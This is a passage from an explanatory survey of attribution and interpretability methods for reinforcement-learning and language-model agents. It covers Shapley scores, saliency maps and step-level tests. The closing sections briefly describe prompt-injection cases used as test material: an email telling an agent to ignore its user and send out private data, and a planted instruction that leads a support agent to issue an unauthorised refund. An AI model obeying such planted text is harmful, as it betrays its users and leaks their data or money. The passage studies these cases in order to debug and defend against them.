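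In 2023, the researchers concluded that attributions for a value function don't meaningfully relate to performance or behaviour. Their 2025 framework keeps these attributions under the name "prediction", which seems fairer. The score of −0.5 correctly describes how the agent's position affects its prospects, and one can forecast a draw between perfect players without looking at the board. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence of what the agent relies on.

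### When a decision has no effect on the return

Attributions for the policy have a different limitation. Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a road sign. The first sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles. The car turns right, although the route to the left is equally short. The second sign shows a left arrow and 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives, whereas a right turn would take it off the map and end the trip. The car receives a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for arriving.

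| Junction | Target | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Behaviour: probability of turning left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | Prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines the car's turn but has no effect on its return, which is 8 either way. At the second junction, a car that sees neither feature turns at random and gets an average of (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Either feature is enough to raise this to 9, so the two share the gain of 5. An engineer needs the behaviour scores to understand why the car turned right at the first junction, and the outcome scores to decide which signs to repair first.

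A feature's effect on the probability of the best action can also be a poor guide to its effect on the return when there are more than two actions. In one square of another grid, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing *x* raised the probability of the best action more than knowing *y* did, but the two features contributed equally to the return. Knowing *x* also made the worst action more likely.

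An input can also get different scores for the three targets in a longer task. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent has to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The code is AB and the first guess is AA, so the feedback is that one letter is in the right position. This clue leaves two possible codes. It gets a large positive score for the agent's next guess and for the agent's return, because the agent uses it to narrow down the options. Its score for the forecast is negative, because feedback of zero correct letters would have left only one possible code and a higher expected reward.

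### Hiding a feature in one state or in all of them

The outcome scores described so far hide features in only one state. The agent regains full information when it moves to another state, so the score isolates what the feature contributes to the decision in the original state. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version, which hides the feature in every state. They suggest using it for questions such as which parts of the road system a self-driving car depends on most. Seeing a pedestrian may be vital in a few states, while road markings contribute a little in nearly all.

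We can compare the two versions on a small grid from the 2025 paper. Three squares form a column that leads north to a goal, and a fourth square lies to the left of the bottom one. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A. The agent starts in the left-hand square or at the bottom of the column, with equal probability. It goes east from the left-hand square and north from the others. It therefore makes one seventh of its visits to the left-hand square and two sevenths to each square in the column.

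At the bottom of the column, the return is 7. If we hide both coordinates there, the averaged policy goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. When the agent goes east, it hits the edge of the grid and wastes a step. These wasted steps lower the average return by 1/6, to 6.83. If we hide both coordinates everywhere, the agent loses an average of 1/6 in each of the three squares on its way up, and the return falls to 6.5.

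The global version is closer to what happens when a sensor breaks, but it makes an individual score harder to interpret. A feature's global score in the first state of a run includes its usefulness in every later state, so a high score doesn't show that the agent needed the feature for its first action.

### Negative scores

The same grid shows how information can reduce an agent's return. At the bottom of the column, the coalition values for the outcome are:

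| Coordinates known | Probability of going north | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| *x* only | 1 | 7 |
| *y* only | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1 | 7 |

If the agent knows only *y*, it can tell that it is in the bottom row, where a third of its visits are to the left-hand square. That makes it more likely to go east, which is wrong here. The Shapley values are 1/3 for *x* and −1/6 for *y*. The negative score means that *y* is misleading on average when the agent receives the features one at a time in a random order. It isn't a reason to remove *y* from the agent's input, because an agent with both coordinates does as well as possible.

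People can easily invent a convincing reason for such scores. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues used SVERL on an agent that drives a taxi around a grid, and reported that the *y* coordinate contributed much more than *x* to the return in one state. They explained that not knowing *y* could make the taxi try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. The 2025 paper reports that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, and that *x* contributes more. The mechanism they described was real, but it was only one of several effects that the Shapley value averages.

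A better approach is to treat the reason as a hypothesis and test it. In a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. The researchers suspected that seeing that a square was unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The behaviour scores supported this, since each unopened square contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it.

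### Dependence on the states the policy visits

All three coalition values depend on how often the agent visits each state, which can change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose 80% of the runs in Gridworld-A start in the middle row instead of the bottom one. The agent then makes a sixth of its visits to the bottom row, and the average *Q* for going north rises from 8.5 to 8.83. The score of *y* in state 1 changes from −0.5 to −0.83, although the policy, the value function and the state are unchanged. Scores computed from training runs may therefore differ from those computed after the agent is deployed.

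Using the visited states can also give credit to a feature that the policy ignores, as in the example of the two coins that always match. If the car's software reads only the arrow, the distance still gets half the credit, because on the usual route the distance alone is enough to identify the turn. Marginal replacement would give the distance a score of zero.

Beechey and colleagues accept marginal replacement as an alternative but prefer the conditional rule. They share the objection to impossible inputs, and add that neural networks usually use every input at least a little, so few inputs are truly irrelevant. Even so, an auditor can't conclude from a behaviour score of 0.25 that the car uses the distance.

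Scores are also hard to summarise over many states. The 2025 paper proves that a feature's behaviour scores always average to zero over the states the policy visits, weighted by frequency, and so do its prediction scores. This is because conditional replacement only redistributes the policy's probabilities among matching states, so hiding features leaves the overall average unchanged. In Gridworld-A, for example, *y* scores −0.5 in the bottom row and 0.5 in the middle row, and the agent visits the two rows equally often. Outcome scores don't have to average to zero. The robot's gauge has an outcome score of 0.83 when the battery is low. The score is 0 when the battery is high, where searching is the only action the averaged policy can take. The weighted average is about 0.28.

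### Learning the scores instead of computing them

With *n* features, computing exact scores requires 2^*n* coalition values for every state, and each value is an average over the states the agent visits. The Minesweeper game has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so calculating the scores for one state directly could involve more than 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit of exact computation. Scores for outcomes are even harder to compute, because each coalition gives the agent a different policy, whose return has to be estimated.

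Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores for all states together. For behaviour, it has two stages:

1. The first network estimates the coalition values. It learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from partly hidden states, as in Frye and colleagues' method for conditional averages.
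2. The second network receives a complete state and outputs a score for every feature. It learns to make the scores in each coalition add up to the coalition's gain over knowing nothing, with the same weights as KernelSHAP. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features, so that the total is exact.

FastSVERL handles predictions in the same way. For outcomes, it also trains a value network that takes the state to be explained and the coalition as extra inputs. This one network can estimate the return for every combination of the two, whereas a direct approach would need a separate estimate for each.

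Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome coalition values and for the outcome scores. Errors in the first network carried over into the second. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so if the errors were close to this limit, scores of 0.25, like those for the road signs, would be uncertain. In a game with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, the researchers could still check behaviour and prediction, with similar results, but could not compute exact outcome scores.

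Training took longer as the number of states grew, but the number of features made little difference. In the largest game, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the two behaviour networks each settled after roughly a million updates or fewer. The method can therefore run at that scale, but this doesn't show that its scores are accurate there. The second network's training error measures only how well it fits the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. In one example from this game, the features of recent guesses had the most influence and the unused rows had almost none. This is plausible, but there were no exact scores to compare it with.

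The first network may be unnecessary. In a variant of the method, Beechey and Şimşek replaced the average action probability with the probability from one random visited state that matched the kept features. Individual values are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. On the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values. A matching state is easy to find in that game because it has only 53 states, but finding one could be much harder among billions.

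FastSVERL can also explain an agent that is still learning, by updating the explanation networks whenever the policy changes. Errors stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 explanation updates per policy update, but with one or two they rose sharply while the agent was improving quickly. With too few updates, an explanation can therefore be out of date when the agent's behaviour is changing most.

### Whether importance for actions predicts the return

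Outcome scores take a lot of computation, so it would help if the features that strongly affect an agent's actions were also the ones that matter most for its return. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*. In one task the agent lands a spacecraft, and in the other five it moves a robot forward as fast as possible by applying forces to the robot's joints.

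They used KernelSHAP to explain each agent's actions in 1,000 observations. A feature's importance was its average absolute SHAP value, adjusted for how much each action normally varies and averaged over the actions. They then fixed one feature at its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the return. If importance for actions predicts the return, fixing a more important feature should lead to a lower return, so importance and return should have a strong negative correlation.

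| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return after hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 27 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 11 | −0.04 |

For the swimmer and the lander, a feature's importance was a good predictor of how far the return fell when that feature was hidden. It was a rough predictor for three of the robots and useless for the hopper, because hiding any one of the hopper's features caused almost the same collapse in the return. Noise in the SHAP values probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because the researchers used 1,000 background samples for this test and a separate experiment had shown that even five gave tolerable errors.

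Videos of the failures suggest that early termination is a better explanation. When hiding a feature of low importance ruined the return, the robot had usually fallen over or reached a position that ended the episode. A small error in one action can topple a hopper, whereas a swimmer can't fall. Engelhardt and colleagues speculate that this explains the failures, and that SHAP may also handle interactions between features poorly. They also found that hiding several features together often ruined the agent's performance even when hiding each one alone had little effect, as happens when features are redundant.

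Part of the hopper's collapse also came from how the researchers hid the features. A fixed average may be inconsistent with the rest of the robot's posture, and the original agent had never learned to manage without the missing feature. When the researchers trained new hopper agents from the start without one of the features, most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent that had every feature. So the remaining features usually contained enough information to hop well. There are therefore at least three different measures of how much the return depends on a feature, based on whether the agent receives a constant in its place, follows SVERL's averaged policy or can relearn the task without it.

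An average return can also fall between two kinds of episode and describe neither. Without the angle of its front tip as an input, the swimmer did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. It could still sense how fast the tip was turning, but when the tip stopped at one side, it had to guess which side.

The sign of a SHAP value is also easy to misread when an agent acts over time. One of the swimmer's speed readings had a large positive score for a motor's action and, about 15 steps later, a large negative one. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that the motor had reversed, as it does in every stroke. The reading pushed the action in whichever direction the motor was going, so the change of sign didn't mean that the reading's importance had suddenly changed.

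### Explaining a recurring pattern

Some problems are visible only across many actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, and only its frequency needs explaining. They propose a behaviour measure *m*(π), a number that measures how strongly a policy shows such a pattern. For tailgating, it could be the average probability that a car doesn't slow down, over a fixed set of situations in which it is close to the vehicle ahead.

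They suggest adapting SVERL by replacing the expected return with *m*(π). The result would measure how much each feature, such as the distance to the next vehicle, contributes to the car's tendency to tailgate. Such a measure needs only action probabilities, so the agent wouldn't have to be run for each coalition. Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented the adaptation, but they provide a driving simulator and an example measure, built from six situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later.

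The adaptation would fail for one natural choice of measure, the average probability that the music service plays the song over all the requests it receives. SVERL's conditional replacement leaves that average at 10% whichever features it hides, so every feature would score zero. Behaviour scores cancel over the visited states for the same reason. The tailgating measure avoids this problem because it covers only some of the situations the car encounters.

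Choosing those situations is itself difficult. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, if the measure is based on lane changes 20 metres behind another vehicle, a policy that waits until it is 10 metres away will seem not to overtake. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure that includes them could show a pattern that never occurs on the road.

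## Whether saliency maps reveal an agent's strategy

A strategy governs many actions, so researchers often look for one by watching a video of a game with a saliency map drawn over every frame. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents clear a narrow tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounces between the bricks and the ceiling and scores quickly. In one agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied, the far left of the wall abruptly became salient for the state value and stayed so for the next 70 frames.

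It is tempting to conclude that such an agent has learned to aim at tunnels. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The tunnel is salient over many frames.
2. It is salient because the agent's network represents it as a tunnel.
3. That representation makes the agent aim the ball there.

The map is direct evidence only that changing those pixels changed the network's output. This could also happen if the network responds to a dark patch in that corner of the screen and has nothing resembling the concept of a tunnel.

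### How often researchers check

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for saliency-based claims about agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 equated the salient region with the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The papers reported further experiments for only three of the claims.

In one of those three experiments, the researchers collected more maps from other runs of the game. In the other two, they changed what was on the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet next to its usual path. The agent went past without collecting it, as one would expect if it was repeating a memorised route.

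Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a diver in the game Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy", and it isn't clear what observation would count against that. Another was that a racing agent celebrated before it had reached its target.

### Changing the picture and changing the game

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues drew a causal diagram of an agent playing a video game. The game keeps a hidden state, which includes the position of every object, and draws the pixels from it. The network computes logits from the pixels, and the logits determine the action. Behaviour is what we see when this process repeats over many frames.

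Saliency methods intervene on the pixels and leave the game state alone. When an investigator blurs the ball in Pong, the game still has a sharp ball at the same position, and no game state would have produced the blurred picture. Atrey and colleagues intervene on the game state instead and let the game draw the new picture. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
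|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Same | Same | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Same | Reflecting the board in a line of symmetry |
| "Fat-hand" | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Semantics-preserving changes are the most useful for testing a claim about a concept. If the network represents tunnels, moving a tunnel slightly to the left should leave it about as salient as before, because it is still a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this with ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets experimenters set each object's position. They trained agents on two games and made three kinds of saliency map for each, using gradients, Greydanus's blur, and Iyer and colleagues' object removal.

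### A tunnel in a new place

One experiment in Breakout shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel through them became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so a second test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency around the tunnel still didn't match the original, which suggests that the tunnel's location affected saliency at least as much as the fact that it was a tunnel.

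This is good evidence that the agent has no general representation of tunnels, but weaker evidence about whether it aims for them, because the researchers measured saliency after each change and not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may have learned to aim at the one tunnel it usually digs without being able to recognise tunnels elsewhere.

### A false score

The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to tell how far along its usual route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

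- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died earlier. But the saliency of the score over time was almost the same as in the unaltered game. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at 0.274, one quantity accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other.

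The paper describes the correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The researchers seem to have calculated those p-values by treating about 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, which exaggerates the certainty. They also set saliency to zero and held the reward constant after an early death, which could by itself produce some correlation. The results therefore support the conclusion that the relation is weak more firmly than the conclusion that it is statistically significant.

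The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent's behaviour, since falsifying it harmed the agent's play. But nearly identical saliency accompanied quite different results, so the maps could not show how the agent used the score. The fall in reward doesn't show this either. An agent that uses the score as a guide would do worse with a false one, but so might an agent that is merely disrupted by a combination of score and board it has never seen.

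### Enemies near and far

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured enemies' saliency and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies are more salient.

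| Map | Correlation in ordinary play, five enemies | Correlation after moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object removal | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

The apparent pattern with object removal was mostly an illusion. The paper reports no correlation for the blur maps, but in its appendix all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close. Most of that relation disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. It could have come from something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as the part of the route where enemies tend to come close.

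This shows that higher saliency isn't a sign that the agent has noticed an enemy nearby, though the agent may still avoid enemies.

### What the agent remembers

The agents in these three tests had feed-forward networks, which carry nothing over from one decision to the next. Many agents have recurrent networks, which update an internal memory at every step. Greydanus's blur leaves that memory of earlier frames intact.

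A simple invented agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose it tracks the height of a ball by combining memory with the current picture:

new estimate = 0.8 × (height predicted from memory) + 0.2 × (height in the current frame)

Suppose also that a perturbation makes the ball appear 10 pixels too high, and that the logits change in proportion to the estimate. For an agent without memory, the estimate would be wrong by the full 10 pixels. Greydanus's score squares the change in the logits, so for this agent the scores compare as follows:

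| Frames perturbed in a row | Error in the estimate | Score, as a share of the score without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 pixels | 4% |
| 5 | 6.7 pixels | 45% |
| 10 | 8.9 pixels | 80% |

On a map of single frames, the ball would hardly show up, although this agent does nothing except follow the ball.

A one-off perturbation measures what the latest frame adds to the agent's memory, while a lasting one measures how much the agent depends on seeing the object at all. An engineer needs the one-off perturbation to test whether a robot can tolerate one dropped camera frame, and the lasting one to test whether it can tolerate dirt on the lens.

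An action can also have a cause that came before the recent frames being perturbed. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. The agent turns right because it picked up the blue key some time ago. If the current frame no longer shows the key, a saliency map of that frame cannot give it a score. Gajcin and Dusparic add that saliency maps also leave out the agent's current goal and plans, which can be causes too.

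### When a different action changes the game

An investigator can apply a lasting perturbation to the ball in a recording or in a live game. In a recording, the next frame is the same whatever the agent does, which isolates the effect on the agent's memory and output. In a live game, a different action moves the paddle, and the agent then sees frames that the recording doesn't contain.

An agent's strategy includes what it would do in frames that don't occur in its ordinary games. Two Pong agents could play identically even though one follows the ball and the other repeats a memorised series of moves. If an experimenter pushed each paddle a little off course, the agent that follows the ball would correct the error, while the other would stay off course and miss. Saliency maps made from their ordinary games cover only frames in which both paddles are on course.

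Collecting more maps from the same games helps less than one might expect. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three 2,000-frame episodes, but if a game barely varies between episodes, 6,000 maps may cover few distinct situations. Measuring the effect of altering a whole step requires running the game onward from that step.

### The Pong agent whose map left out the ball

One of Greydanus and colleagues' best-known examples shows all these difficulties. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. The saliency map suggested otherwise. As the ball approached, very little was salient except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". After the kill shot, saliency centred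 on the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues think the agent hardly needs to look at the ball or the opponent because both move deterministically. In their view, it has learned a precise series of actions that almost always wins a point, and has overfitted to this one opponent.

The agent also had a recurrent network with 256 memory units, so it may have been following the ball closely from memory, like the invented agent above. This second reading is an inference from how the method works. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but don't propose this reading for the map. They found that sensitivity to memory peaked just before the ball reached the paddle, which loosely fits it.

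Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later converted other recurrent Pong agents into finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. The machine for a perfect Pong agent needed as few as three states, one for each action. Each kind of observation led to the same action whatever state the machine was in, so this policy didn't need memory. This is evidence against the memory reading, though it comes from a different agent with a much smaller memory.

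Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined another Pong agent with a kill shot. Its finite-state machine branched once per round, and a gradient-based map showed that the choice of branch depended mainly on the ball and the tips of the paddles. The branch reflected a minute difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, although it looked like a strategic decision. When the researchers deleted every branch but one, the machine played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen and still won 21 points, the maximum. The same was true of the agents for all seven Atari games they tried.

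This supports Greydanus and colleagues' reading by showing that a recurrent agent can win at deterministic Pong without looking at the ball. It doesn't show that the agent ignored the ball before the researchers removed the branches. The result also depends on the game being predictable. In a lunar landing task with random variation, deleting branches removed only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points.

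In a deterministic game, each picture comes at a predictable moment, so the picture and a count of the steps so far carry the same information. That is how one Pong policy could play without memory and another without observations. Because the picture and the count are redundant, like the two inputs to an OR, blurring the picture may have little effect on an agent that uses both. Both readings also involve memory, since an agent needs some kind of memory to play a fixed sequence. They differ over whether the agent remembers the ball or its place in the sequence.

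A third possibility is that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to judge roughly where the ball is, because the built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggests that agents trained against such an opponent use its paddle as an extra indicator. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their Pong agents scored highly, and the maps suggested sensible reasons for their actions. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, the agents couldn't catch the ball.

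Greydanus's map didn't highlight the opponent's paddle either. That isn't decisive, because the ball and the opponent's paddle may be redundant too. Changes to the game would separate the three readings better than another map. If each reading were the whole explanation, we would expect these results:

| Change to the game | Agent plays a fixed sequence | Agent remembers the ball | Agent follows the opponent's paddle |
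|---|---|---|---|
| Put the ball on a new course, in full view | Misses | Returns the ball | Returns the ball |
| Hide the ball from the moment the opponent hits it | Returns the ball | Misses | Returns the ball |
| Hide the opponent's paddle | Returns the ball | Returns the ball | Misses |

Atrey and colleagues list the original Pong claims among those without a follow-up experiment. Given the later results, a fixed sequence is the most plausible interpretation, but those results come from other agents.

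### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, provided that researchers state each one in a form that an experiment could contradict. Researchers would state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results from it.

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps showed no response to the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The maps gave them something to check, but didn't prove why the agent played badly.

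An investigator can also find hidden weaknesses without a saliency map. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games the agents had trained on. Scores fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs, and the researchers attribute the drop to shortcuts. But a game can be altered in many ways, and a saliency map can help an investigator choose which to try first.

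Beylier and colleagues cite the low rate of testing in Atrey's survey. They track each object's share of total saliency during training. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle for agents trained with all four algorithms, before their play noticeably improved. The agents then diverged, and those trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

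This suggested that changing the bricks would affect the first two more. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the others were hardly affected. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Beylier and colleagues also investigated the cause. DQN and QR-DQN learn partly from a store of past experience, which can repeat rare arrangements of bricks many times. When the store was smaller, the bricks' share of saliency fell, and DQN agents performed better with the new colours. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, so the store is probably not the whole explanation.

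The researchers made agents choose which ball to play in a two-ball version of Pong. Over 100 trials each, the agents most often chose the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change the preference. In one variant, the second ball never earned a reward, but agents still responded to it and sometimes played it, so the saliency matched a real but unhelpful behaviour.

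A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons, and the agents relied more on input from the arm's joints than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved, and the buttons became more salient. However, the new agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the originals, so the experiment compares agents that had learned the task well with agents that mostly hadn't. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested memorisation more directly.

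This approach reduces the problem of memory, because the game-playing agents receive four frames at a time and have no other record of the past. But it requires the investigator to name the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues note that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label. A tunnel is also a relation, because it is a gap among bricks. The recolouring experiment shows that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show whether any of them aims to make a tunnel.

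## Finding which step of a run caused the outcome

An investigator can find which steps of a run affected its outcome by perturbing steps instead of features. This means changing the agent's action at one step, letting the run continue and seeing whether the result changes. A game of Pong, for example, lasts for thousands of frames, but the agent's actions affect who wins a point in only some of them. What the agent does hardly matters while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but one wrong move just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle can lose the point.

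### Steps where any action would do

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network to find the steps that don't matter. This mask network reads the state at every step and outputs 0 or 1. After a 0, the agent takes its own action. After a 1, it takes a random action other than the one it chose. Training makes the following difference as small as possible:

|expected return with the mask − expected return without it|

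The mask network must also randomise at least a set share of the steps, because otherwise it could bring the difference to zero by never outputting a 1. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the network outputs a 0 there. The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, not a value function. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with a bonus for every randomised step.

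Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II. The agents' returns with the mask differed from their original returns by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. In Pong, the most important frames were those in which the ball was approaching the agent's paddle.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rankings by forcing random actions throughout the stretch of each run that a method rated most important and measuring how much the reward changed. In every game, the reward changed more when they used StateMask's rankings than when they used those of three earlier methods. Part of this advantage may come from the test's use of random actions, which StateMask also uses. In a separate experiment, they attacked the agents during the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. Attacks based on StateMask's rankings cut the Pong agent's win rate by 85 percentage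 points, compared with 63 for the best alternative. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, StateMask's lead was smaller than the standard deviation of its results.

Random actions have an advantage over grey squares because the game that follows is always a real one. But they can take the agent into situations that its own policy would never reach, where it may play badly for unrelated reasons. The mask can also hide important steps. If one move usually gains two points and another usually loses two, randomising both may leave the return unchanged, a problem that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. And if either of two moves is enough to win, the mask network can randomise one and keep the other, which makes the kept move look crucial and the randomised one worthless.

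### Deleting entries from an agent's history

When a language-model agent issues a wrong refund, the developer usually has a single run to explain. The record of that run contains user messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's reasoning. The developer can delete one entry and recompute the probability of the refund. This is occlusion again, with the entries as features.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, delete single sentences, after a cheaper search has found the entries worth examining. The search reveals the history one entry at a time and records how much each entry raises the log-probability of the final action *a*:

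gain(*i*) = log *p*(*a* | entries 1 to *i*) − log *p*(*a* | entries 1 to *i* − 1)

In the entries with the largest gains, each sentence *s* gets the sum of a score for being necessary and a score for being sufficient. Here *H* is the history up to and including the entry that contains the sentence:

drop(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *H*) − log *p*(*a* | *H* without *s*)

hold(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *H*)

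The researchers built eight test cases with the model Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the highest-scoring sentence said the laptop had helped the user earn $800. In another case, the highest-scoring text was an email's instructions to ignore the user and send out private data.

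Five people marked the sentences they thought responsible for each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had chosen. The top-scoring sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deletion alone and for ContextCite. Those percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement with human readers also measures only how plausible the attributions seem to people.

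The gains depend on the order in which entries arrived. Suppose a customer states a booking number and a lookup then repeats it. The customer's message gets nearly all the credit because the number is already in the history when the lookup result appears. Deleting either entry alone has little effect because the other still contains the number, as with an OR whose inputs are both true.

Deletion also reintroduces off-distribution inputs. If an investigator deletes the result of the lookup, the history contains a call that never returned, followed by a message about details that nobody supplied. No real run would produce such a history, and the model may react to the gap. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) doesn't use deletion.

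Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often these methods find the right entry. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,351 runs and labels one entry in each as the main cause of the agent's behaviour. It compares deletion with an incremental method based on Qian and colleagues' gains. The table gives the share of runs in which the labelled entry ranked first.

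| Behaviour to explain | Incremental | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Accuracy fell when other entries came between the cause and the behaviour. For unsafe actions, deletion found the cause in 85% of runs when the cause came immediately before the action and in 37% otherwise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the intervening entries offer competing explanations. Another possible reason is that later entries repeat what the cause contained. A language model produced the labels, which were later checked, and the researchers accept that some runs have more than one reasonable explanation.

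The benchmark in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* reduces this ambiguity with 1,396 specific questions, such as where the booking number in a flight cancellation came from. Across three small models, deletion ranked the correct source first for 32% to 45% of the questions, and the researchers' own gradient-based method did so for 38% to 57%. Deletion did better with one of the models. A full system that combined the three models' rankings and used a language model to settle disagreements reached 64.5%. The best large commercial model they tested reached 60.4% by reading the history directly.

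### Running the agent again from a step

All these methods leave the later steps unchanged. To find out how an earlier decision affected the outcome, the investigator has to change that decision and let the agent continue from there.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issued the refund, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

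Shah's software can change a step in five ways. It can redraw the agent's action from the unchanged policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The agent then makes all its later decisions again.

By forcing an action, an investigator can answer a precise question, such as whether the run would have ended well if the agent had asked a manager first. But the investigator may choose an action that the agent would never take. Resampling draws only from the actions the agent's own policy produces in that situation, so the run that follows is one that could have happened.

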